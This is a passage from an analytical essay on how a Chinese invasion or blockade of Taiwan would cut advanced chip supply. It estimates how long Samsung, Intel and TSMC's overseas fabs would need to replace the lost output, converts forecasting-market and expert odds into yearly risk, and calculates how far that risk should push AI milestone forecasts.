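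Permits explain part of the difference. According to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), they take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where the law sets a maximum time for some approvals. After a war, governments could waive many of these rules, but they would find it harder to replace Taiwanese builders. Three of the five main contractors TSMC used in Arizona came from Taiwan.

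A lack of customers has also held up fabs, and a severe shortage would remove that obstacle. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Samsung's work at Taylor stalled through 2024 and into 2025 because it had no committed buyers and its yields were low, so the delays there are a poor guide to how fast Samsung could build in an emergency.

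The new fabs would also need EUV machines. If each of Taiwan's 400,000 advanced wafers a month has 20 EUV layers, the fabs make

400,000 × 12 × 20 = 96 million exposures a year.

At Patel's rate of 590,000 exposures per machine, this takes about 160 machines. The true number may be lower, since 5 nm chips have fewer EUV layers. ASML plans to build about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. If replacement fabs got all of them, they would have enough before the end of 2028. If half went to memory makers and other customers, and output then stayed at 110 a year, the fabs would not have enough until about 2030.

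Fabs need hundreds of other machines, and the makers of those machines also have long backlogs. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* reported in 2025 that backlogs at ASML and Applied Materials could delay TSMC's American fabs. If Taiwan's output were lost, the machines already on order for TSMC's new plants in Taiwan would become available to other buyers, which would shorten the wait.

Building factories, equipping them and completing the first year of production overlap only partly, so four years is an optimistic estimate for matching Taiwan's present volume, and six is plausible.

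### Reaching a good yield

TSMC's Arizona fab is the best evidence that a new site can work well. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that its early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues caution that TSMC had run the 4 nm process in Taiwan for more than two years before moving it abroad, so engineers had already solved most of the problems. They also note that the Arizona fab began with dies of about 1 square centimetre, while TSMC was making Nvidia dies of almost 8 square centimetres in Tainan.

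Yield depends heavily on die size. If defects fall at random, the chance that an 8-square-centimetre die has no defects is the yield of a 1-square-centimetre die raised to the eighth power. The table applies this to recent reported yields, assuming each is for a 1-square-centimetre die.

| Process | Reported yield | Defect-free at 2 cm² | Defect-free at 8 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, 4 nm | 92% | 85% | 51% |
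| Intel 18A | 70% | 49% | 6% |
| Samsung 2 nm | 55% | 30% | less than 1% |

These figures are only illustrative, because companies rarely say which die a yield refers to and designers can rescue many flawed dies. Still, the figures suggest that Nvidia could not simply have its largest dies made at Samsung or Intel in 2027. It would have to use several smaller dies for each accelerator, as AMD already does. That requires a different design and more advanced packaging.

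Yields at Samsung and Intel will probably improve, but Samsung still has to prove that it can reach competitive yields and stable output in Texas (Liang, 2026, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*). Intel plans to start large-scale production of its next process, 14A, in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*). New processes usually start with low yields, so an emergency programme would probably do better to keep expanding 18A.

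### Engineers and suppliers

TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to employ 6,000 people, or about 2,000 each. It typically plans fabs that make 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, so replacing 400,000 wafers a month would take 13 to 16 fabs and around 30,000 staff. TSMC has about 72,000 employees in Taiwan. If half of them could leave, the new fabs would have enough experienced staff, but getting them and their families out during a blockade would take a large airlift.

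Patel considered such an airlift in his interview and thought it would achieve little in the short run. The engineers would have the know-how but would have to wait for fabs to work in. Even in peacetime, only a limited number of people are willing to move. TSMC discussed a fab in the United Arab Emirates with American officials, and SemiAnalysis suggests it would have competed with Arizona for the same Taiwanese engineers.

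TSMC's first attempt to make chips in the United States shows how slowly an organisation can adapt. In 1996, TSMC and three of its customers set up WaferTech, a fab in Washington state. Costs were far higher than planned, and the fab took four years to reach normal operation. Its profit margins stayed 20 to 25% lower than those of Taiwanese fabs making the same products. TSMC's Arizona project has gone better, partly because the company learned from WaferTech and sent many experienced staff.

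Getting supplies would be another difficulty for TSMC's Arizona fab. Most of TSMC's raw material suppliers have no plant in Arizona, so the fab still depends on shipments and engineers from Asia. In Taiwan, TSMC can get anything it needs within an hour, according to one of its senior executives. In 2025, a fault at an Arizona gas plant run by the supplier Linde sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers, and the fab's quarterly profit fell from about $140 million to $1.4 million. A fab far from its suppliers needs larger stocks of materials, and if the Arizona fab lost its Taiwanese suppliers, it would have to find and test substitutes while trying to expand.

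### Taiwanese chips in chipmaking machines

New fabs would need machines that contain many chips, some of which come from Taiwan. Patel compares this circular dependence to a snake eating its own tail.

Losing Taiwan's chips would probably delay the production of lithography machines by months, not years. As Patel notes, the machines don't use very advanced chips, and some of those chips already come from outside Taiwan. Foundries in the United States, Europe, Singapore, Japan and China make similar ones. ASML builds fewer than a hundred EUV machines a year, so it needs few chips compared with a carmaker, and governments would have a strong reason to give it priority. It would still have to redesign and test some circuit boards, and a single missing part can delay a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

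Such priorities matter because the shortage of ordinary chips would be severe. TSMC had capacity for more than 17 million wafers in 2025, measured in 30-centimetre equivalents, and most of its fabs are in Taiwan. Less than a quarter of that capacity was for chips at 5 nm and below. Makers of cars, medical equipment and chipmaking machines would be looking for replacements for the rest.

### Why published estimates differ

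Estimates of the recovery time range from less than two years to several decades. They disagree mainly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What has to recover | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | The best process technology | Rivals are about one generation behind TSMC |
| At least 3 years and $350 billion | The capacity of all Taiwanese foundries | Money, machines and staff are available |
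| About 15 years | World chip output, after a fall to early-2000s levels | Know-how and equipment supply are lost too |
| Decades | Advanced logic in the United States | The country starts from zero |

Twenty months is a reasonable guess for matching the technology. Samsung and Intel have in one sense already matched it, since they and TSMC all began making 2 nm-class chips in 2025. Their yields are still behind TSMC's, but a customer who needed a few thousand wafers could get them. AI depends on volume, though, and the estimate doesn't cover when a customer could get a hundred thousand wafers a month.

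The figures of three years and $350 billion come from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body. The study gave three years as a minimum, and the evidence from Arizona supports that. Its cost estimate is out of date. TSMC's plan for Arizona comes to about $26 billion for each of ten fabs, including packaging and research. At that price, the 13 to 16 fabs needed to replace Taiwan's advanced wafers would cost about $350 billion to $420 billion, and replacing the older fabs would cost extra.

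The 15-year estimate dates from 2022, before TSMC had made any advanced chips in Arizona. Its starting point is too low, because Samsung, Intel and the memory makers would keep most of their fabs, and these alone make far more capable chips than the whole world did in the early 2000s. Its reasoning is still relevant, because the estimate of four to six years would be much too short if a war also cut off South Korea and Japan, or if TSMC lost most of its engineers.

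SemiAnalysis gives the longest estimate, saying it would take decades to rebuild advanced logic "from zero". It was warning against letting Intel and TSMC's American fabs disappear. The United States wouldn't be starting from zero in late 2026, because both companies make advanced chips in Arizona.

### How many AI chips the world could make without Taiwan

Patel gave a rough figure for AI. If Taiwan's fabs were lost near the end of the decade, he said, Intel and Samsung might supply 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year, instead of the hundreds that the world would otherwise be making. He did not explain the calculation, but his other figures allow a check. A gigawatt takes about 61,000 logic wafers, so 10 to 20 gigawatts would need

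610,000 to 1.22 million wafers a year,

or about 51,000 to 102,000 a month. Intel's Fab 52 and Samsung's Taylor plant could together make up to 90,000. His range is therefore plausible if AI companies get most of both plants, and somewhat optimistic given the yields on large dies.

Patel left out TSMC's Arizona fabs. At 50,000 wafers a month, they could add almost 10 gigawatts a year, with better yields and no need to redesign the chips. Samsung's Korean lines could add more. The total might be 20 to 30 gigawatts if packaging were available and nearly all the wafers for Apple, Tesla and Intel's own processors went to AI chips instead. Governments might well prefer to share the wafers more evenly.

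The severity of the loss depends on when the shock happens. The world probably added about 28 gigawatts of AI chips in 2026. After a shock in 2027, AI companies would get very few new chips for a year or two, and supply could then return to near its 2026 level. By 2030, normal supply might be 200 gigawatts a year, and a supply of 20 gigawatts would be a tenth of that. New fabs outside Taiwan increase the number of chips that could still be made after a shock, but the loss relative to the trend grows unless those fabs expand faster than Taiwan's.

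### Arguments over moving production abroad

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, called American efforts to bring chipmaking home "a very expensive exercise in futility". He believed that TSMC was efficient because its fabs, suppliers and engineers were close together in Taiwan. Yields in Arizona have since weakened the claim that the chips can't be made elsewhere. The higher cost of making them in America matters little for AI, because the wafer is a small part of an accelerator's price.

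Thompson thinks supporting TSMC's competitors would help more than asking TSMC to build more fabs, a risk the company has already declined. TSMC's caution means that cloud companies lose revenue when they can't get enough chips. He expects TSMC to invest more only if it fears losing orders to Samsung or Intel, whose new fabs would also add to the world's capacity. He admits that being an early customer of these competitors is dangerous, because a designer may spend years moving a chip to a worse process with worse service and save little money.

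He also thinks this is how companies would eventually reduce their dependence on Taiwan, because they respond to lost sales but rarely pay to insure against a war that may never happen. Events in 2026 partly support his view. The shortage at TSMC pushed orders to other foundries and packaging companies, according to *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026). Intel signed its first outside customer for 18A in November, though Stan (2026) could not name it in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*. By December, some customers were considering buying shares in Intel or paying in advance to secure capacity, according to *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026).

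But some buyers seem willing to pay for safety. TrendForce reported in May that Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm were taking geopolitics into account when they reserved capacity in Arizona. Patel believes Elon Musk chose Samsung's Texas plant for Tesla's chips largely because of the risk to Taiwan. Using Arizona protects the first four companies against an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan, but the plants there belong to TSMC, so the four still depend on one company's research and investment decisions.

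Many people in Taiwan worry that moving chip production abroad will make the island less safe. They see the industry as a "silicon shield" because countries that need Taiwan's chips have a reason to defend it. If factories in Arizona could replace those in Tainan, the United States would lose less by staying out of a war. But about 70% of TSMC's newest capacity is due to remain in Taiwan, so the Arizona factories won't be able to do that for many years.

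Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, argues instead that TSMC's investment gives the United States a larger economic stake in the company and could draw it into a war with China that it should avoid. His argument is stronger while the Arizona fabs depend on Taiwan for packaging, materials and new processes, because the investment gives the United States less reason to fight once the fabs can operate without Taiwan.

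Thompson would also keep China dependent on Taiwan. He wants Chinese companies to be able to buy Nvidia's chips and order their own from TSMC, so that China would lose too if it attacked the fabs. He argues that if the United States alone had powerful AI, destroying TSMC would become China's best strategy. His proposal would conflict directly with American export controls, and it would protect the fabs only if China's leaders care more about chips than about Taiwan.

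## How likely a Taiwan conflict is and how far it should shift AI forecasts

Forecasting sites have recently put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at about 5% to 10% a year. American officials think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely but worry more about later years. Many possible conflicts would leave the fabs standing, so about 3% a year is a reasonable working estimate of the chance of a shock that cuts off Taiwan's chips for years. At that rate, the risk adds five or six months to the average forecast for an AI milestone four years away. It adds about a year if the milestone is ten years away and almost nothing if it is due in 2027.

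### Forecasting sites

In July 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 20% before 2028, 30% before 2030 and 41% before 2035. These are their combined answers to *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). By November, 886 people had answered the question, and the figure for 2028 had halved to 10%.

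The play-money Manifold market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32% in May 2026. In *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Baram Sosis quoted older Manifold readings of 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. He thought the 22% figure was perhaps a bit high and had bet accordingly.

Polymarket's traders bet real money, and its market defines an invasion more loosely. It pays out if China begins "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion" of the territory Taiwan governs, including any inhabited island. An attack on Kinmen, a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, would count even if no missile landed near a fab. The price on 29 July 2026 implied a 13% chance by the end of 2027, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, which tracks the market.

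Prices for unlikely events in the distant future also tend to be too high. A trader who bet against an invasion that day paid 87 cents to receive a dollar 17 months later. If the true chance were 5%, the expected return would be

0.95 ÷ 0.87 − 1 ≈ 9%

over the whole period, or about 6% a year. Few people will tie up their money for that, so the true chance could be well below 13%.

Forecasts for a blockade are higher than those for an invasion. In June 2025, Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) stood at 40% for a blockade before 2030 and 70% for one before 2035. Only 90 people had answered, and neither the number of respondents nor the forecasts had changed by November, so this is weaker evidence than the invasion question.

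*Taiwan*, by the consultancy Continuum Economics, put the chance of an invasion or full blockade in 2027 at 5–10% after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By August, the consultancy had raised its estimate for a full quarantine of all of Taiwan or just one of its islands in 2027 or 2028 from 10–15% to 20%, because of the Chinese coast guard's recent actions.

These forecasts cover different periods, so the table converts each to a constant yearly chance. If the chance over *n* years is *P*, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). Manifold's 32% covered about 3.6 years, which gives

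1 − 0.68^(1/3.6) ≈ 10% a year.

| Forecast | Date | Event | Chance | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2025 | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 30% | 8% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32% | 10% |
| Polymarket, from Orrery | July 2026 | Attack to seize any inhabited territory by the end of 2027 | 13% | 9% |
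| Metaculus | June 2025 | Full-scale blockade before 2030 | 40% | 11% |
| Continuum Economics | Mid-2026 | Invasion or full blockade in 2027 | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Continuum Economics | August 2026 | Full quarantine in 2027 or 2028 | 20% | 11% |

The Metaculus figures from July 2025 also imply that the danger declines after 2030. If no invasion has happened by then, the chance of one in the following five years is (41 − 30) ÷ 70, or 16%, about 3.4% a year.

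### Surveys of experts

Surveys of foreign-policy experts give more alarming numbers, but these are harder to interpret. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, surveyed 447 people from 72 countries in November and December 2025 for its *Global Foresight 2036*. 70% believed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that, according to TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036*.

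That 70% is a share of respondents, not a probability. In the previous year's survey, people counted if they "somewhat or strongly agreed" that China would use force, according to Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035*. Someone who sees a 55% chance could honestly agree. Suppose that those who agreed in 2025 saw a 60% chance on average and everyone else saw 20%. The average would be

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

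over ten years, or about 6% a year, which is close to the forecasting sites. The respondents were also gloomy in general. According to Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 40% of them foresaw another world war.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed experts and officials about a milder event for Stares (2025), *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026*. The roughly 620 who responded, about 4% of those invited, gave an even chance that Chinese pressure would cause "a severe cross-strait crisis" in 2026, involving the United States and other countries. Such a crisis might not involve fighting, so this is not an estimate of the chance of war.

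The gap between experts and forecasters also appears in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (Von Sydow, 2024), which reviewed forecasts made between 2013 and 2023. Many experts thought some use of force was likely within ten years, while forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low. The two views are compatible, because force short of an invasion is much more likely than an invasion. In September 2026, a Stanford scholar urged Taiwan and the United States to prepare for this milder kind of crisis as well as for full-scale war, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. must counter China gray-zone pressure* (2026).

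### American intelligence and Taiwan's 2028 election

Many warnings about 2027 go back to Chinese leader Xi Jinping's order that the armed forces be able to take Taiwan by that year, their centenary. The order did not set a date for an attack. The US intelligence community's annual threat assessment, published on 18 March 2026, found that China did not then plan to invade in 2027 and had no "fixed timeline for achieving unification" (reported in Washington Examiner's *China pursuing nonviolent unification with Taiwan, unlikely to invade in 2027*, 2026). It added that Chinese officials know an amphibious invasion would be "extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure" (reported in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026).

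By October American officials had become more confident that China was unlikely to invade Taiwan in 2027. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report based on four unnamed sources, gives two main reasons. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has set back military preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on a military commission that once had seven. China also wants to wait for the result of Taiwan's election in January 2028, which might bring in a government friendlier to China.

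The same sources expected more danger afterwards, especially if President Lai Ching-te won re-election. "I think 2028 becomes pretty sporty," one official said. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, is more optimistic. It thinks the purges make an attack unlikely in 2028 too, and perhaps in 2029, because China may be losing both the ability to attack and its sense of urgency.

These assessments describe current plans, which can change, and none gives a probability. They are still a good reason to put the risk in 2027 below the 5% a year that Metaculus implied in late 2025. They are weaker evidence about the end of the decade, since the officials' main point was that China is waiting.

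### From conflict to a severe chip shock

An invasion would probably stop Taiwan's chip exports for years. A quarantine or the capture of an outlying island might not stop them at all, and TSMC would lose less than a year of production in a six-month blockade. The chance of a severe chip shock is therefore close to the chance of an invasion or of heavy missile strikes on the main island.

The two Metaculus readings imply a risk of about 5% a year up to 2028 and 3.4% a year in the early 2030s. The American assessments point to less than 5% in 2027. A constant 3% a year is a simple average of a safer 2027 and more dangerous later years, but any figure from 1% to 6% is defensible.

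### Whether an American lead gives China a reason to attack

Ben Thompson of Stratechery thinks a decisive American lead in AI would give China a reason to destroy TSMC's fabs. AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories that Chinese missiles could reach without an invasion.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Chinese leaders might try to slow American AI progress, as Washington has tried to slow China's, if they came to believe that the United States was close to a breakthrough and that they could not catch up. The American lead rests largely on Taiwanese chips that export controls keep from China. Cutting off those chips would slow American companies only while they still depended on Taiwan, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect that dependence to last until at least 2030. China would therefore have a reason to act before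 the fabs in Arizona could replace those in Taiwan.

They expect politics, rather than AI, to remain the main factor. They also note that China's economy is fragile, that its forces have little combat experience and that its leaders may regard talk of human-level AI as hype.

The number of chips already installed weakens the case for such an attack. Destroying the fabs would leave the American lead in compute in place for years and cut off most of China's own supply of new chips. An early attack would slow American AI the most, but that is when Chinese leaders would have the least reason to risk it. The longer they waited for proof that AI was decisive, the less an attack would slow American AI, because in Gan's model a late freeze in compute barely slows research that AI has already taken over.

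Leaders can misjudge all this, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that perceptions matter most. The AI race probably raises the chance of an attack somewhat, but nobody has a good way to measure by how much. None of the published probabilities separates the AI motive from the others.

### Whether shared dependence restrains both sides

The opposing argument is that Taiwan's "silicon shield" gives the United States a reason to defend the island and also restrains China, which needs the chips too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) recommends that Washington use America's dependence on the island's chips to make the business case for Taiwan's stability, both at home and with Beijing.

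The United States is becoming more dependent on Taiwan. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 partners there, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first custom chip. This gives American leaders a stronger reason to prevent a war, though it doesn't guarantee that they would fight one.

Export controls have weakened the restraint on China. They have already cut Chinese companies off from Taiwan's best AI chips, so China would lose less by destroying the fabs, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick point out. Chinese regulators are also considering a rule to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that this is a sign Beijing doesn't want Taiwan for its fabs, because a country planning to seize TSMC would be unlikely to stop its own companies from relying on it. That is persuasive, but the rule would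 also remove one of China's reasons to leave the fabs alone.

The remaining shield is mostly the damage a war would do to China's whole economy, which Bloomberg Economics estimated at 11% of output in the first year. Much of that damage would deter China even if Taiwan made no AI chips, because a war would also end trade with America.

### A war for other reasons

Sosis thinks both arguments give AI too large a role. A war could easily start before either government takes advanced AI seriously. Xi has tied his legacy to unification and is in his seventies, and his last party congress as leader may be in late 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations article also notes that China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than large language models.

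This is the most convincing of the three views because it fits how officials on both sides talk. The American officials in the Reuters report attributed China's timing to elections and military readiness, but disagreed about whether China would wait for the 2028 American presidential election.

If the causes of a war over Taiwan have little to do with AI, forecasters can treat the yearly chance of war as roughly independent of how fast AI advances. If Thompson is right, that chance would rise as American AI got closer to a decisive lead, so fast progress would carry more risk than slow progress. A fixed yearly chance would then be too low for the last year or two before a major milestone.

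### How AI forecasts have treated the risk

Most published AI forecasts leave out the risk of a Taiwan conflict. A few include it as one of many conditions whose probabilities they multiply together, and at least one works through an invasion in detail.

In their 2023 essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders listed ten conditions for AI that could do nearly all human work cheaply by 2043, and multiplied the chances of meeting each. One condition was that no war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, derailed progress. They gave this a 70% chance, which implies a yearly risk of such a war of about 1.8% over 20 years. Their final result was 0.4%. Removing the war condition would raise it only to about 0.6%, so the risk to Taiwan accounts for little of their pessimism.

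One objection is that Samsung and Intel could take over from TSMC, so a war would delay AI but not stop it. This is a good objection to a 20-year forecast, because if chipmakers needed six years to replace Taiwan's output after a war in 2030, seven years would still remain before a 2043 deadline. It is weaker against forecasts for the next five years, since Samsung and Intel could not expand fast enough. Multiplying an AI forecast by the chance of avoiding a war is therefore valid only if a war would delay the milestone past the deadline.

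*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as they build superhuman AI. According to Sosis, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan in the scenario only in response to the American lead in compute, and the group's overall forecasts don't mention the possibility of a conflict. He thinks it is reasonable to leave such shocks out of a model, but that forecasters should say they have done so and estimate how likely the shocks are.

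*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a 2025 post, reruns the *AI 2027* scenario with an invasion in March or November 2026. OpenBrain starts with nine times DeepCent's compute. Without a war, OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's grows fivefold, so DeepCent catches up in January 2031. The invasion cuts American companies' supply of new chips to between a twelfth and an eighteenth. The US government responds by giving OpenBrain its rivals' chips, which multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5.

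The post then tries two assumptions about how progress depends on compute.

| Progress depends on | Invasion in March 2026 | Invasion in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of compute, and China steals an OpenBrain model | American lead shrinks to three months | American lead shrinks to eight months |
| Compute in direct proportion | DeepCent catches up by mid-2028 | DeepCent catches up by late 2028 |

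In the first version, the United States keeps its lead if China doesn't steal the model. In the second, a November invasion lets DeepCent catch up by early 2028 if OpenBrain doesn't receive its rivals' chips. The main risk raised in the post is that a shorter lead would leave American developers no time to slow down and make their AI safe.

The simulation probably exaggerates how fast China would catch up. In the text, an invasion forces both countries to rely on domestic chips, but the code reduces only OpenBrain's supply, while DeepCent's keeps growing fivefold a year. A war would more plausibly cut China's supply of new chips by half to three-quarters. Another error understates how fast China would catch up, because the code lets the reduced American supply start growing 3.4-fold a year immediately, before anyone could have built new fabs. Both invasion dates have passed, so the post is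 now useful mainly for showing how much such a result depends on which countries lose chips.

### The expected delay

A simpler calculation is enough to show how far the risk should move a forecast. Suppose a milestone is four years away, a severe shock has a 3% chance of happening each year, and any shock before the milestone delays it by four years. The chance that the shock comes first is

1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.1147,

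or about 11%. The expected delay is 0.1147 × 4 ≈ 0.46 years, or five and a half months.

This average combines about an 89% chance that the milestone arrives on time with an 11% chance that it arrives four years late. If the original date were certain, the median forecast wouldn't move.

Real forecasts are uncertain, so suppose that without a shock the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time between two and six years from now. Adding the shock changes the forecast as follows.

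| | Without the shock risk | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 years | 4.5 years |
| Median | 4.0 years | 4.2 years |
| Date with a 90% chance of arrival | 5.6 years | 6.8 years |
| Chance of arrival within four years | 50% | 46% |

The risk moves the median by less than two and a half months but the 90% date by more than a year. Forecasters can therefore nearly ignore it if they publish only a median, but they should extend the late end of their range if they publish one.

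The next table varies the inputs, again with a fixed date for the milestone.

| Yearly chance | Years to milestone | Delay if a shock comes first | Chance that it does | Added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4 | 4 years | 11% | 5.5 months |
| 1% | 4 | 4 years | 4% | 1.9 months |
| 6% | 4 | 4 years | 22% | 10.5 months |
| 3% | 4 | 18 months | 11% | 2.1 months |
| 3% | 4 | 6 years | 11% | 8.3 months |
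| 3% | 1 | 4 years | 3% | 1.4 months |
| 3% | 2 | 4 years | 6% | 2.8 months |
| 3% | 10 | 4 years | 26% | 12.6 months |

A four-year delay is a pessimistic assumption. Chipmakers might need four to six years to replace Taiwan's output, but some supply would return earlier. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a two-year freeze in compute delays AI by only 15 to 18 months. AI systems that do much of the research could shorten the delay further. A six-year delay would probably require a war that also stopped production in South Korea and Japan.

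Milder events add little to the expected delay. If a long blockade had a 4% chance each year and delayed AI by eight months, it would push back the mean forecast date for a milestone four years away by just over a month. An earthquake that closed the Tainan fabs for six months, with a 1% chance each year, would add about a week.

Only forecasts that leave out the risk need this correction. An extrapolation of past growth in compute leaves it out, because no severe shock happened in those years. Survey respondents may already have allowed for a war in the dates they give, in which case adding the delay would count the risk twice.

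### Why nearer milestones are less exposed

The nearer a milestone is, the fewer years there are in which a shock could come first. The table shows this effect but understates the difference between near and distant milestones, because it uses the same four-year delay whenever the shock happens. A shock shortly before a milestone would delay it much less, because most of the necessary research would be complete and AI companies would have nearly all the chips they needed.

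Suppose instead that AI progress continues at half speed after a shock. A shock one year before the milestone then delays it by one year, and a shock four years before delays it by four. With a 3% yearly chance, the expected delay is

- less than a week for a milestone one year away,
- about three weeks for one two years away,
- 2.8 months for one four years away,
- 10.8 months for one eight years away.

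If the milestone is twice as far away, the expected delay is roughly four times as long, because the shock has twice as long to happen and, if it happens, delays the milestone by twice as much on average. The last figure is the least reliable, since progress could fall below half speed in a long shortage or recover as new fabs open.

At the pace METR has measured since 2023, AI models would complete tasks that take people a month in mid-2027. A war over Taiwan is unlikely before then and could hardly delay this milestone, so the forecast needs no adjustment. For a forecast that AI will surpass human scientists only in the mid-2030s, the risk of war should push the mean date later by perhaps a year, and by more if fabs outside Taiwan grow too slowly to replace the island's output.

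China's apparent decision to wait for Taiwan's election widens the difference. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe shock is 1% in 2027, 3% in 2028, and 4% in both 2029 and 2030. The chance over all four years is still about 11%, but the chance over the first two falls from 6% to 4%. The election result in January 2028 would be a good reason to revise the later figures.
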